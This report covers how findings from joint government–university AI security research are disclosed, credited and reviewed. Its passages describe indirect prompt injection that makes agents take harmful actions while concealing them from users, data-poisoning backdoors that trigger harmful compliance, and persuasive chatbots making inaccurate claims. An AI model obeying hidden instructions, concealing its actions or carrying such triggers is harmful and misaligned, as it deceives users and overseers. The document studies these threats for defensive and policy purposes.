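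If *a* reports arrive each week and the maintainers check *c*, the backlog after *t* weeks is (*a* − *c*) × *t*. A report that arrives then must wait (*a* − *c*) × *t* ÷ *c* weeks for the maintainers to clear the backlog. For example, if 12 reports arrive each week and the maintainers check five, the backlog grows by seven a week and reaches 91 after 13 weeks, or about 90 days. A report arriving then would wait about 18 weeks.

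| Case | Reports arriving per week | Reports checked per week | Backlog after 13 weeks | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two volunteers, four hours a report | 12 | 5 | 91 | 18 weeks |
| A third volunteer joins | 12 | 7.5 | 59 | 8 weeks |
| Better reports halve the checking time | 12 | 10 | 26 | 2.6 weeks |
| A filter removes half the reports | 6 | 5 | 13 | 2.6 weeks |

In the first case, reports that arrive after about nine weeks wait more than 90 days. Those that arrive after only three weeks wait more than 30 days, so with a 30-day deadline the reporter could publish a critical flaw before either volunteer had opened the report. Reading the most serious reports first would help, but the volunteers would have to trust the reporter's own rating. Actual delays would probably be longer, because the example leaves out the time needed to write and test patches.

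Filtering reports and making them easier to check each help more than adding one volunteer. OpenSSF and OSTIF plan to keep checking reports and patches before they reach maintainers, as they did after the AI Cyber Challenge. The Linux Foundation and several companies have also launched Akrites, a body to coordinate finding and fixing flaws in important open-source software. Separately, the Linux Foundation announced that companies had given $12.5 million in grants for open-source security.

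Anthropic's policy is to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. This protects volunteer maintainers, but it moves part of the backlog to Anthropic without shortening it. The unreported flaws remain in software that people use every day, and the maintainers do not yet know about them.

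## Which findings go to governments or companies and not to the public?

In tiered release, researchers give different audiences different amounts of detail. A team with thousands of working attacks might describe them in general terms in a paper, send each company the ones that work on its own products, and give a government institute the whole collection. Unlike an embargo, which ends on an agreed date, tiered release may permanently withhold from the public what the companies and governments received.

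### A competition in attacking AI agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a large public competition in late 2025 with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. It offered $40,000 in prizes to people who could hijack AI agents by indirect prompt injection, which is hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

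*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempted attacks by 464 participants on 13 models. Of these, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. No model resisted every attack, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then divided up the data.

| Who | What they receive |
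|---|---|
| The public | The paper, the test environments without the attack texts, and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model |
| Researchers who ask | An evaluation on the full benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks |
| Developers that took part as partners | All the attack data for their own models and for open-weight models |
| UK AISI and CAISI | The full competition data |

The 95 public attacks are about 1% of those that succeeded. The organisers chose attacks that had not worked on any closed model (one whose developer keeps its trained parameters private). They also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on several models, but described these only in outline to prevent misuse. The paper prints a few examples of attack wording in addition to the 95.

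Universities have no tier of their own. An outside professor can use the public environments to try her own attacks on any model, which is enough to confirm that agents are vulnerable. She cannot recalculate the published ranking of the models, because she does not have the attacks used to produce it. She could ask for an evaluation on the full benchmark, but it would rely on Gray Swan's attacks, which she might not see.

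Even the institutes could not reproduce the figures exactly, because the organisers tested each attack only once per model, and an attack that had succeeded often failed when repeated on the same model. The figures also don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, and Gray Swan had asked companies to switch off additional filters.

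### Who lacks the most useful attacks?

Sending each developer the attacks on its own models seems fair, because the developer can fix the models and its competitors don't get working attacks on them. Companies might otherwise refuse to take part.

The rule works less well for attacks that transfer from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues ran the 2,679 benchmark attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Anthropic receives those attacks because they beat its model, but OpenAI may never see them unless Gray Swan also passes on the results of the transfer tests. OpenAI could learn more from them than from many of the attacks that participants aimed at its own models.

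The partners also receive the attacks on open-weight models, but these are a poor substitute because none of the benchmark attacks on Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The makers of some open-weight models may receive even less. Dziemian and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among the companies that helped to design the scenarios, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba, whose models were also targets. If those three were not partners, American companies may know more about the flaws in Chinese models than their developers do.

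Only Gray Swan and the two institutes can compare all the attacks, so the institutes are well placed to warn a company about an attack that first succeeded on a competitor's model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the centre plans to use the data to give feedback on future competitions and improve its own security tests. It doesn't mention warning companies or say whether the centre may share the data with other agencies.

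The institutes had also worked on an earlier, much larger Gray Swan competition in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The institutes coordinated the judging, in which AI systems made the first decisions and government experts could hear appeals. The organisers built a benchmark of 4,700 attacks and planned to publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private. They wanted to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks.

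Gray Swan now runs the later competition regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026. If the data rules have stayed the same, the institutes' private collection gains new data several times a year.

The organisers could release old attacks after developers retire the models they were aimed at, but they would first have to test the attacks on newer models. The benchmark attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and still worked 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The organisers could repeat the test every year and release the attacks that no longer work on any current model. Academics would then eventually get most of the data, and the organisers would have to justify withholding the rest.

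### What does UK AISI withhold?

The AI Security Institute withholds some entire subjects as well as individual attacks. In its research agenda, it attributes this to the sensitivity of its work. It lists dual-use science as one of six main areas of risk but defines it in only one line.

The institute is much more open about cyber-attacks. It describes a set of more than 80 automated tests and explains how teams of cyber and AI experts probe a model to find the limit of its abilities. It also prints a sample question from its tests of whether models will help criminals. The agenda doesn't show which kinds of scientific task the institute uses in its tests on dual-use science. An attacker might learn from a list of those tasks which steps officials consider most difficult or dangerous, so there is a reasonable case for withholding it. But without the list, outside biologists can't point out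 that a test is too easy or measures the wrong skill.

According to the agenda, the institute shares its findings mainly with AI developers, other parts of the British government, the US government and "national security partners". It also engages more broadly with the network of national AI institutes and many other governments. The agenda does not specify what each recipient gets, but the US government presumably receives more detail than most members of the network. The institute also turns its findings into best practices and standards for use abroad, and smaller institutes may receive much of its knowledge in that form.

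University researchers are not on this list. The institute hopes its agenda will encourage them to study the same problems. Some are its partners and see unpublished work, but others may spend months rediscovering something that several governments already know. The institute could reduce this waste by privately telling researchers when a question is settled, although even that might reveal something sensitive.

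Some of the institute's secrecy is easier to defend. It published AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks, at a 2025 academic conference but kept some of the tasks private. It now uses both the public and the private tasks to test models before their release. The private tasks help show whether developers have trained their models on the public ones. Other researchers can still examine the method and use most of the test, so this restricts them much less than leaving out a whole field.

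### How far can readers check joint testing?

UK AISI and CAISI have both worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short notice that directs readers to the companies' own posts. The companies gave AISI access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The notice does not identify any model or flaw, or say how long any repair took.

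Readers can be fairly sure that this testing took place, because the institute and both companies acknowledge it. They have much less evidence of how well it worked. Outsiders cannot repeat a test that relied on private tools, and an institute that wants access to the next model has some reason not to embarrass its developer. The company under test may also publish the government's verdict itself. For example, when Anthropic brought back Fable 5, the public learned from Anthropic that CAISI's researchers thought highly of its new safeguards.

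The institutes could make the work easier to judge, without publishing any attacks, by releasing yearly totals of the flaws they reported, the flaws companies repaired and the flaws that could still be exploited when the institutes retested them. The competition paper withholds nearly all its attack texts, but it is still far more informative than the notice on joint testing because it explains the method and gives results for each named model.

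By contrast, UK AISI itself published an account, in August 2026, of the incident with AI agents in its cyber tests.

### When intelligence agencies keep a flaw secret

Governments may also want to use the flaws they know about. An intelligence agency can sometimes break into a target's computer through a software flaw that the maker has not discovered, but it loses this advantage if it reports the flaw and the maker repairs it. Britain and the United States each use a procedure called an equities process to decide whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it secret.

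*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the American rules. An agency that discovers a flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it. The National Security Agency (NSA), as secretariat, notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If they disagree, they have another seven to look for a compromise before the Equities Review Board decides, by vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council process. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the product's maker within seven business days.

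The board can also inform allied governments at a classified level, or tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

GCHQ (2018) published the British process a year after the American one. A flaw goes first to a panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies and then to an Equity Board, which can include other departments. The chief executive of the NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm, decides the harder cases. In exceptional cases the decision can go to GCHQ's director and the Foreign Secretary, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*.

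| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | GCHQ's panel and board, then the NCSC's chief executive | A board from ten departments and agencies, including the Commerce Department |
| When they may keep a flaw | If there is a clear and overriding national security benefit | If there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it |
| Main criteria | Possible repairs, intelligence value, and the risk of leaving the flaw in place | Defence, intelligence and law enforcement value, relations with industry, and relations with other countries |
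| Main exceptions | Flaws reported to the NCSC; flaws shared by the United States | Flaws that security researchers find and mean to disclose quickly; some flaws covered by partner agreements or sensitive operations |
| Review of flaws they keep | Within 12 months | Every year |

Tech Monitor reports the British criteria, and ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports the 12-month limit. The full list of American exceptions is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell how much the public rules leave out.

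### Should governments keep flaws at all?

Supporters of retention argue that keeping a flaw secret can help the state protect people. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the British process, says in *The Equities Process* that such flaws can help prevent terrorist attacks or identify people who sexually exploit children. According to the American policy, using a flaw is also sometimes the only way to discover a serious intrusion already under way.

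Critics reply that an agency cannot guarantee the flaw will stay secret. The NSA lost control of EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software, and attackers used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks. SecurityWeek puts the cost to industry at hundreds of millions of dollars. Chris Morales of the security company Vectra told SecurityWeek that attackers usually get in by deceiving people, which suggests that agencies may sometimes not need the flaw.

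Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended the process on different grounds in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, arguing that the intelligence agencies would look for flaws even if the NCSC were independent, and that the NCSC would then have less say over what happened to those flaws. This is a good reason to include defenders in the decision, but it doesn't show that keeping any particular flaw secret is right.

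Supporters of disclosing every flaw argue that fixing products used by billions of people protects many more of them than secret intelligence work can. Those who defend keeping flaws secret reply that a patch protects only the people who install it. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft had released a patch. Attackers can also study a patch to find the original flaw, so users who are slow to install it may end up worse off. Other governments would probably keep the flaws they find secret anyway.

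How well these arguments apply to AI depends on how the model is released. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can add a safeguard for all its users at once, so users being slow to update is not a good reason for secrecy. It is a much better reason with an open-weight model, because old copies stay in use.

Intelligence agencies probably have little use for most jailbreaks, since governments can already test some models with weakened safeguards. A hidden way to control an AI agent that reads a target's email would be far more tempting. Gray Swan's competition data therefore contains the kind of flaw an agency would be most likely to want to keep to itself.

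Outside supervision of these decisions is limited. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that almost all the British decision-makers came from the intelligence community. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's staff watched one meeting of the Equity Board in 2019, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. They recommended that GCHQ consider how ministers could better supervise the process, and IPCO expected GCHQ to start sending the Foreign Secretary an annual report. The commissioner's supervision was voluntary at first but has had a legal basis since December 2022. In the United States, officials must write an annual report with at least an unclassified summary, and they may send it to Congress.

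Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure suggested publishing how many flaws each government discloses and how many it withholds. Those totals would reveal no secrets about any particular flaw, and the public could see whether disclosure is the normal outcome.

### Do the equities processes cover AI research?

Neither the 2017 American policy nor IPCO's description of the British process mentions AI models, UK AISI or its academic partners, so neither shows whether a jailbreak that a university discovers with an institute could go through an equities process.

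The American policy applies to all parts of the federal government, including civilian staff and contractors, so its general wording covers CAISI. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that somebody could exploit. An attack that makes an agent send out private files clearly fits this definition, but a jailbreak might not, because the policy excludes some misuse of a device's available features.

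Most joint research with a university will probably stay outside the American process. The policy has an exception for security researchers who intend to disclose quickly. It also treats a flaw as publicly known, and therefore ineligible, once the maker is aware of it. A team that tells the companies early therefore probably keeps the flaw out of the process and speeds up the repair. But if the attack also works on the model of a company the team has not told, the flaw in that model might still qualify. The same could be true of the attacks in the competition data that transfer between companies' models.

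Under the American policy, a non-disclosure agreement with a private partner can also limit the government's options, for example when a company has lent CAISI an unreleased model.

The British process covers flaws that the intelligence community discovers. UK AISI is not an intelligence agency, so its discoveries appear to fall outside the process, though its work with the NCSC makes this less certain. Townsend quotes the NCSC as saying that anything reported to it "is exempt from the equities process and will be disclosed". That promise accompanied a service for outside reports, run through HackerOne, so it may not apply to a flaw that an NCSC employee helps to discover, or that a UK AISI researcher mentions to a colleague there.

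The hypothetical student should therefore ask her two colleagues at the institute which other parts of government they plan to tell, and when. If they want to consult the NCSC before writing to the companies, they could send the report through its public service, or first get written confirmation that the same promise applies. A doctoral student at the Laboratory for AI Security Research has more reason to ask, because GCHQ is one of the laboratory's partners and might count a joint discovery as its own.

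## Who is named as an author, and who answers for the paper?

A paper's authors get the credit for it and have to answer for it if somebody finds a mistake. At a university, the same people can normally do both. In joint research with a government, an official may do much of the work but be unable to give her full name or discuss all her evidence.

### What earns authorship?

The best-known test comes from medicine. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the guidance of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author must do all of the following:

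1. contribute substantially to the idea or design of the research, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. draft the paper or review it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approve the final version; and
4. agree to be accountable for the whole work, which means making sure that somebody properly investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity.

An author doesn't need to have run every experiment, but should know which co-author is responsible for each part. People who meet only some of the criteria belong in the acknowledgements. Raising money, general supervision of a research group and language editing are not enough by themselves to earn authorship. Anyone who meets the first criterion should have the chance to meet the others, so a team leader cannot withhold the draft from a colleague who ran the experiments and then exclude her for not working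 on it.

The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* warns that this test is not always practical when contributors come from several disciplines, and that teams often include "honorary" authors who do not meet it. The council prefers a test proposed by McNutt and colleagues, under which writing is one way to qualify but is not required. An engineer who built the software but wrote none of the text could then be an author.

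Computer science has no single rule for who counts as an author. ACM and IEEE, the two large computing societies, require a substantial intellectual contribution. The big machine-learning conferences mostly let the team decide who qualifies, but they commonly don't allow it to add authors after the submission deadline.

Many publishers also ask who did what. They often use the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), a list of 14 roles, from "conceptualization" to "visualization", that became an American standard in 2022, according to NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*. Having one of these roles does not make somebody an author, according to NISO's *CRediT role descriptors*.

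### What does a government partner contribute?

The table applies the medical editors' test to tasks a government institute might do for a university team. The CRediT role given for each task is the closest match.

| Contribution | Does it earn authorship? | CRediT role |
|---|---|---|
| Lending an unreleased model or computing time | Not by itself | Resources |
| Paying for the project | Not by itself | Funding acquisition |
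| Supervising the group in a general way | Not by itself | Supervision |
| Suggesting the question on the basis of secret threat information | Perhaps, if it substantially shaped the design and the official meets the other criteria | Conceptualization |
| Designing or running experiments | Yes, if the official also works on the paper, approves it and answers for it | Methodology or investigation |
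| Checking a draft for dangerous details | Not by itself | None, if the checker is outside the research group |

Model access is the contribution most likely to cause an argument about authorship. An official who provides it may be essential to the study, as is a hospital that supplies blood samples, but neither can answer for an analysis that other people did. The official's claim would be much stronger if she also helped to choose the tests and interpret the results.

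Secret information is harder to handle. Suppose one of the student's colleagues at the institute knows from intelligence reports that criminals are trying to hijack a certain type of AI agent, and suggests that the team study it. Her suggestion may be a substantial contribution to the design, and she can reasonably be an author if the team's own experiments support everything in the paper. If the paper also claims that such attacks are common, and the only evidence is secret, neither she nor anyone else can answer a reader who doubts it, so the team should leave that claim out.

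Teams can avoid some of these disputes by deciding authorship early. The AI Safety Institute offers academics support ranging from expert advice to hands-on joint work, and lists joint conference papers among the expected results. A professor might think of an institute researcher as an adviser while that researcher expects to be a co-author. ICMJE recommends settling authorship when a team plans the work and revising the decision as the work changes.

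### A data-poisoning study with a company

Data poisoning means planting harmful documents in a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs more documents to poison a larger model. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The largest model in the new study was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). At the average length of the study's poisoned documents, 0.1% of that text would be about 155,000 documents.

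The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and data. For each combination, it planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models with each number of documents, for a total of 72 models. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish.

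The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model. Those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The team found much the same pattern when it trained existing models further, teaching one to switch from English to German and others to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In one of these tests, increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

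Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger training sets give an attacker more places to plant documents while the number needed hardly changes. Their evidence that this number stays nearly constant is strong for models up to 13 billion parameters, but it doesn't cover larger ones. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that companies normally give a model before release. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

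Of the paper's 13 authors, six were from the Alan Turing Institute, four from UK AISI and three from Anthropic. Two of the UK AISI authors were also at Oxford and one of the Anthropic authors was also at ETH Zurich, but nobody was affiliated only with a university.

The paper describes its authors' contributions. Javier Rando of Anthropic and ETH Zurich designed and ran the 72-model experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Alexandra Souly of UK AISI did most of the later experiments. Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of UK AISI and Oxford ran the tests that led to the main hypothesis. Robert Kirk of UK AISI led the writing, to which everyone contributed. Souly and Kirk are the contacts for readers, so questions about the main experiment would go to a government address, although Rando, the person best placed to answer them, worked at Anthropic.

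The team released neither code nor data, because they might help attackers. It argues in its ethics statement that publishing the finding was still right, because the attacks were already in the literature, the team had not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished product, and defenders needed to know that so few documents might be enough. This is a reasonable compromise. A well-funded laboratory could repeat the main experiment from the paper's description. Most university groups could not afford to, and the missing code probably hinders them less than the cost of training the models.

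Souly and colleagues do not mention notifying developers privately. The usual disclosure procedure would not have helped much, since anyone who trains a model on public web pages may have the problem and no single company can fix it.

They used two publicly funded supercomputers, Baskerville and Isambard-AI, and acknowledge support from "His Majesty's Government" without giving an amount. The paper's main text has no competing-interests statement. Readers can see that three authors worked for Anthropic, but not that the company helps fund UK AISI's Alignment Project or lends the institute its models. The team also attacked a model made by OpenAI, a main competitor of Anthropic. The finding is as awkward for Anthropic as for OpenAI, so none of this makes the result suspect, but a few sentences disclosing these ties would have let readers judge for themselves.

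### A study of political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a chatbot good at changing people's political opinions. They posted a preprint in July 2025, and the paper appeared in *Science* that December. The figures below come from the preprint.

The team ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, testing 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements on an issue, talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. The team measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

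Larger models were only moderately more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equally large but given different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told to be as persuasive as possible. But some models became less accurate when they used more facts. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An AI system checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

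The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the team told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. But the participants were paid, and it is less clear how many people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about housing policy with a chatbot.

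The preprint has ten authors. Five were at UK AISI, and two of those were also at Oxford. The other five were at Oxford, the London School of Economics (LSE), Stanford and MIT. No author was a company employee, although the team tested models from OpenAI and xAI.

The contribution statement resembles CRediT but uses some of the team's own categories, such as "model hosting". It credits three UK AISI authors with training models, hosting them and supporting the project, but not with writing. On these roles alone, they would not pass the medical editors' test, and neither would an Oxford author whose only listed role is reviewing and editing the text. This doesn't mean that any of them was an honorary author, since they may have done more than the statement records. Under the McNutt test, the technical work could also qualify without any writing.

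All the code and replication materials are public, which makes the study much easier to check than the poisoning paper but also carries some risk. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing power could use similar methods to build persuasive systems. They made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o by having a second AI system pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The two papers came out within a few months of each other, so UK AISI evidently did not apply a single rule on releasing code.

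The team used Isambard-AI, and one LSE author had support from the Leverhulme Trust, a charity. The acknowledgements do not name whoever paid the nearly 77,000 participants. The preprint has no competing-interests statement, though *Science* normally requires one. Half the authors worked for a government whose policies some participants were discussing. The team reduced this concern by balancing left- and right-leaning positions, registering its plans in advance and obtaining approval from Oxford, MIT and a board at UK AISI.

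A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), tested the team's prediction that AI might exceed even elite human persuaders. It compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and leading competitive debaters, including four world champions.

### How the two papers compare

| | Data poisoning | Political persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Lead institution | UK AISI (first author) | UK AISI and Oxford, with LSE (equal lead authors) |
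| Contacts for readers | UK AISI | Oxford and LSE |
| Company co-authors | Three from Anthropic | None |
| Contribution statement | Yes, by experiment | Yes, by role |
| Code or data | Withheld | Code and replication materials public |
| Disclosure of risks | Ethics statement on the dangers of publishing | Misuse discussed in the text; no separate statement |
| Competing-interests statement | None in the main text | None in the preprint |
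| Venue | Preprint, October 2025 | Preprint, July 2025; *Science*, December 2025 |

Two papers cannot show what is normal. Both teams describe their work as the largest of its kind, and they may have documented it more carefully than a team writing a small workshop paper would. Neither paper has an author from CAISI, so they provide no evidence about American practice. They also cannot show whether anyone dropped out of the author list, or whether other teams gave up on papers that officials disliked.

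A better comparison would select papers by a fixed rule, such as including every 2025 or 2026 security paper with at least one author from UK AISI or CAISI and one from a university, and record the items in the table for each. Even ten papers chosen this way would give only a rough estimate. If four of them withheld their code, the true share among all joint papers could easily be as low as a fifth or as high as two-thirds.

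### Officials as authors

Some officials cannot publish under their full names. The NCSC's author on the proposals for reporting safeguard bypasses, for instance, appears only as "Kate S", next to Robert Kirk of UK AISI. The NCSC is part of an intelligence agency, and its staff have good reasons to hide their surnames, since a hostile state might try to recruit or threaten them. But readers cannot look up Kate S's earlier work or find out whether she has shares in an AI company.

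That matters little for general advice that readers can judge on its merits, but more for an experiment. Journals that follow the medical editors' rules expect every author to complete a disclosure form, so the editor would need to know who the official was even if readers did not. ACM allows pen names if it has accurate contact details for the author. A university could ask for a similar arrangement, in which the editor and the university each have the official's full name and a named academic answers questions from readers. This would protect the official, but she would still find it hard to use the paper in her next job application.

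An institute may also want to sign a paper in its own name, as UK AISI does with many of its web pages, such as its research agenda. For a scientific paper, ICMJE accepts a group name only if the team clearly identifies the members who take credit and responsibility as authors, so "UK AI Security Institute" alone would not be enough. An institute can still investigate a complaint after its researchers have left, but the researchers are the ones who remember why they excluded a data point. The best solution is to name both the individuals and the institute.

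Dual affiliations cause a different problem. Kobi Hackenburg's preprint lists him at both UK AISI and Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) credits UK AISI as a partner but describes him only as a doctoral candidate at the university's Internet Institute. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) also introduces the work through the school's own involvement. Universities naturally advertise their own people, and neither announcement is false, but someone who read only Oxford's description of Hackenburg would not realise that one of the two lead authors also worked for the government.

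Authors with two employers need to know whose rules apply. A researcher who spends three days a week at an institute and two at a university may need the institute's permission to publish something that the university would let her post immediately. It would help if papers stated where each of these authors did the work, as well as listing their affiliations.

Officials often add a disclaimer that the views are their own and not their agency's. This is useful when a paper recommends a policy, because readers might otherwise mistake the recommendation for a government decision. It is less convincing when the agency chose the question, supplied the model and paid for the work. Authors who add a disclaimer are still responsible for their results. NIST's papers commonly include a narrower disclaimer that naming a commercial product does not mean NIST recommends it. A paper that ranks several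 companies' models by how easily they can be attacked has good reason to include a similar disclaimer.

### Who owns the copyright?

Copyright protects a paper's wording and code, but not its facts or method. Anyone may report in their own words how many documents are needed to poison a model, whoever owns the original text.

Work that US federal employees produce as part of their duties has no copyright in the United States. A CAISI researcher therefore has none to transfer to a journal, and publishers usually provide a special form for government authors. A university co-author can still hold copyright in what she wrote. The grant or research agreement may change this, as the NCCoE's consortium terms do.

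The Crown owns the copyright in work that British officials produce in the course of their duties. A UK AISI civil servant who writes part of a paper in that role therefore cannot sign the rights over to a publisher, as an academic might. The government has to license the text, and it often does so on terms that let anyone reuse it. When two people write a text together and their contributions cannot be separated, British law generally requires both copyright owners to agree before anyone else may publish it. A dispute over permission could therefore delay a joint manuscript even if the funding agreement gave the government no right to forbid the paper.

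Dual affiliations complicate this too. If a doctoral student also works for UK AISI, the Crown may own the paragraphs she wrote as an official, while she or her university owns the ones she wrote as a student. A short agreement at the start to publish everyone's text under an open licence would remove the need to work out who owns each line.

### If the institute withdraws its authors

Suppose the invented team submits its paper on day 42, and a week later the institute tells its two researchers to take their names off it. The two researchers had designed half the experiments and run all the tests on the first company's unreleased model.

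Under the medical editors' rules, the journal should ask for an explanation and for signed agreement from all the authors, including the two who are leaving. It leaves disputes over who deserves to be an author to the institution where the team did the work, but here there are two institutions, and one of them asked for the change. A conference may have only a deadline for changes to the author list.

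The student cannot remain sole author, because she would be taking credit for other people's work and would have to answer for tests she may never have seen. Thanking the two researchers in the acknowledgements might not be possible either. ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from anyone named there, because readers might assume that the person endorses the conclusions.

The simplest solution is to remove the tests on the unreleased model and have somebody at the university repeat the other experiments. The student and whoever repeats them could then answer for everything that remains. They would still need to disclose where the idea came from, perhaps by stating that researchers at a government institute contributed to the design but are not authors. If the institute objected even to that, the university would have to decide whether it could honestly publish.

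Repeating the experiments would take far less time if the team had prepared for it. From the first day, the university should keep its own copies of the code, model versions and results that it is allowed to hold, and the authors should record who is responsible for each experiment. The institute could also agree in advance to withdraw names only before submission and to explain its reasons in writing.

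## Who reviews the work before it is published?

A joint paper can go through four checks. The university's ethics board reviews the experiments, the government clears its employees' work, companies look for confidential or dangerous details, and a conference or journal arranges peer review. An institute that has already checked the manuscript is less likely to pull its researchers' names from the paper at the last minute.

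### University ethics review

University ethics boards exist mainly to protect people who take part in research. Three boards approved the political persuasion study, but a team that tests jailbreaks on its own computers may have no participants. The board may then decide it has nothing to review, even if publishing the method could endanger many people.

In a similar case, researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately sent flawed code to the maintainers of Linux without their consent. The university's ethics board concluded that this was not research on human subjects, but the maintainers objected strongly. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, cite the case as one reason security conferences began to set their own ethics rules. They also point to earlier work on ethics boards' lack of technical expertise.

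A board normally decides on a written plan before the experiments start. The decision can take weeks, or longer if the board wants changes, and a rejected team can usually revise its plan and reapply. Reviewing plans in advance suits medical trials better than security research, where a team may unexpectedly find a serious flaw months after approval. A board could allow for this by asking at the outset whom the team would tell about a flaw and how long it would wait before publishing. Hantke and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal for standard self-assessment questions on disclosure that boards could adopt.

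ACM CCS, one of the leading security conferences, tells authors that approval from a review board is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient" to show that they behaved ethically.

### Clearance at NIST

A paper with an author from CAISI needs NIST's approval before the team submits it to a publisher. NIST typically has five people read it: the author's group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a member of the Editorial Review Board. The board's chair then makes a quick final check. The readers consider whether the data support the conclusions, the text is clear and unbiased, and each measurement comes with an estimate of its uncertainty.

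NIST's public description of the process gives no time limit for the review. If the five readers took three working days each, one after another, the review would take three weeks, half the time the hypothetical team has before its deadline. An outside co-author has to ask her NIST colleague where the review stands.

Under NIST's rules, authors should avoid naming commercial products, and NIST evaluates such products only under a formal agreement. This is awkward for research on jailbreaks, because a paper that ranks several companies' models can hardly leave out their names. CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, so exceptions are evidently possible, but a university should ask about them before it runs the tests.

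The U.S. Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, bars officials from approving or rejecting fundamental research because of its implications for policy, budgets or management (*Public Communications*, 2008). A manager could therefore stop a paper because its statistics were wrong, but not because its results embarrassed the administration.

A paper loses this protection, because it no longer counts as fundamental research, if it also discusses policy or contains proprietary or classified information. One paragraph calling for regulation could be enough, as could a confidential detail about the first company's unreleased model. The paper would then become an "official communication", which officials may judge on wider grounds. They should also send it to the press office if the subject is controversial, though press officers still may not alter the scientific substance. The team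 would be better off putting its policy recommendations in a separate article.

A NIST researcher whose paper is refused has 45 days to appeal to a senior career official. If she wasn't given a reason, she can ask for one and should get it within two business days. The official should also rule on her appeal within two business days, but the original decision only has to be "timely". A university co-author can't appeal herself, because the right belongs to the employee.

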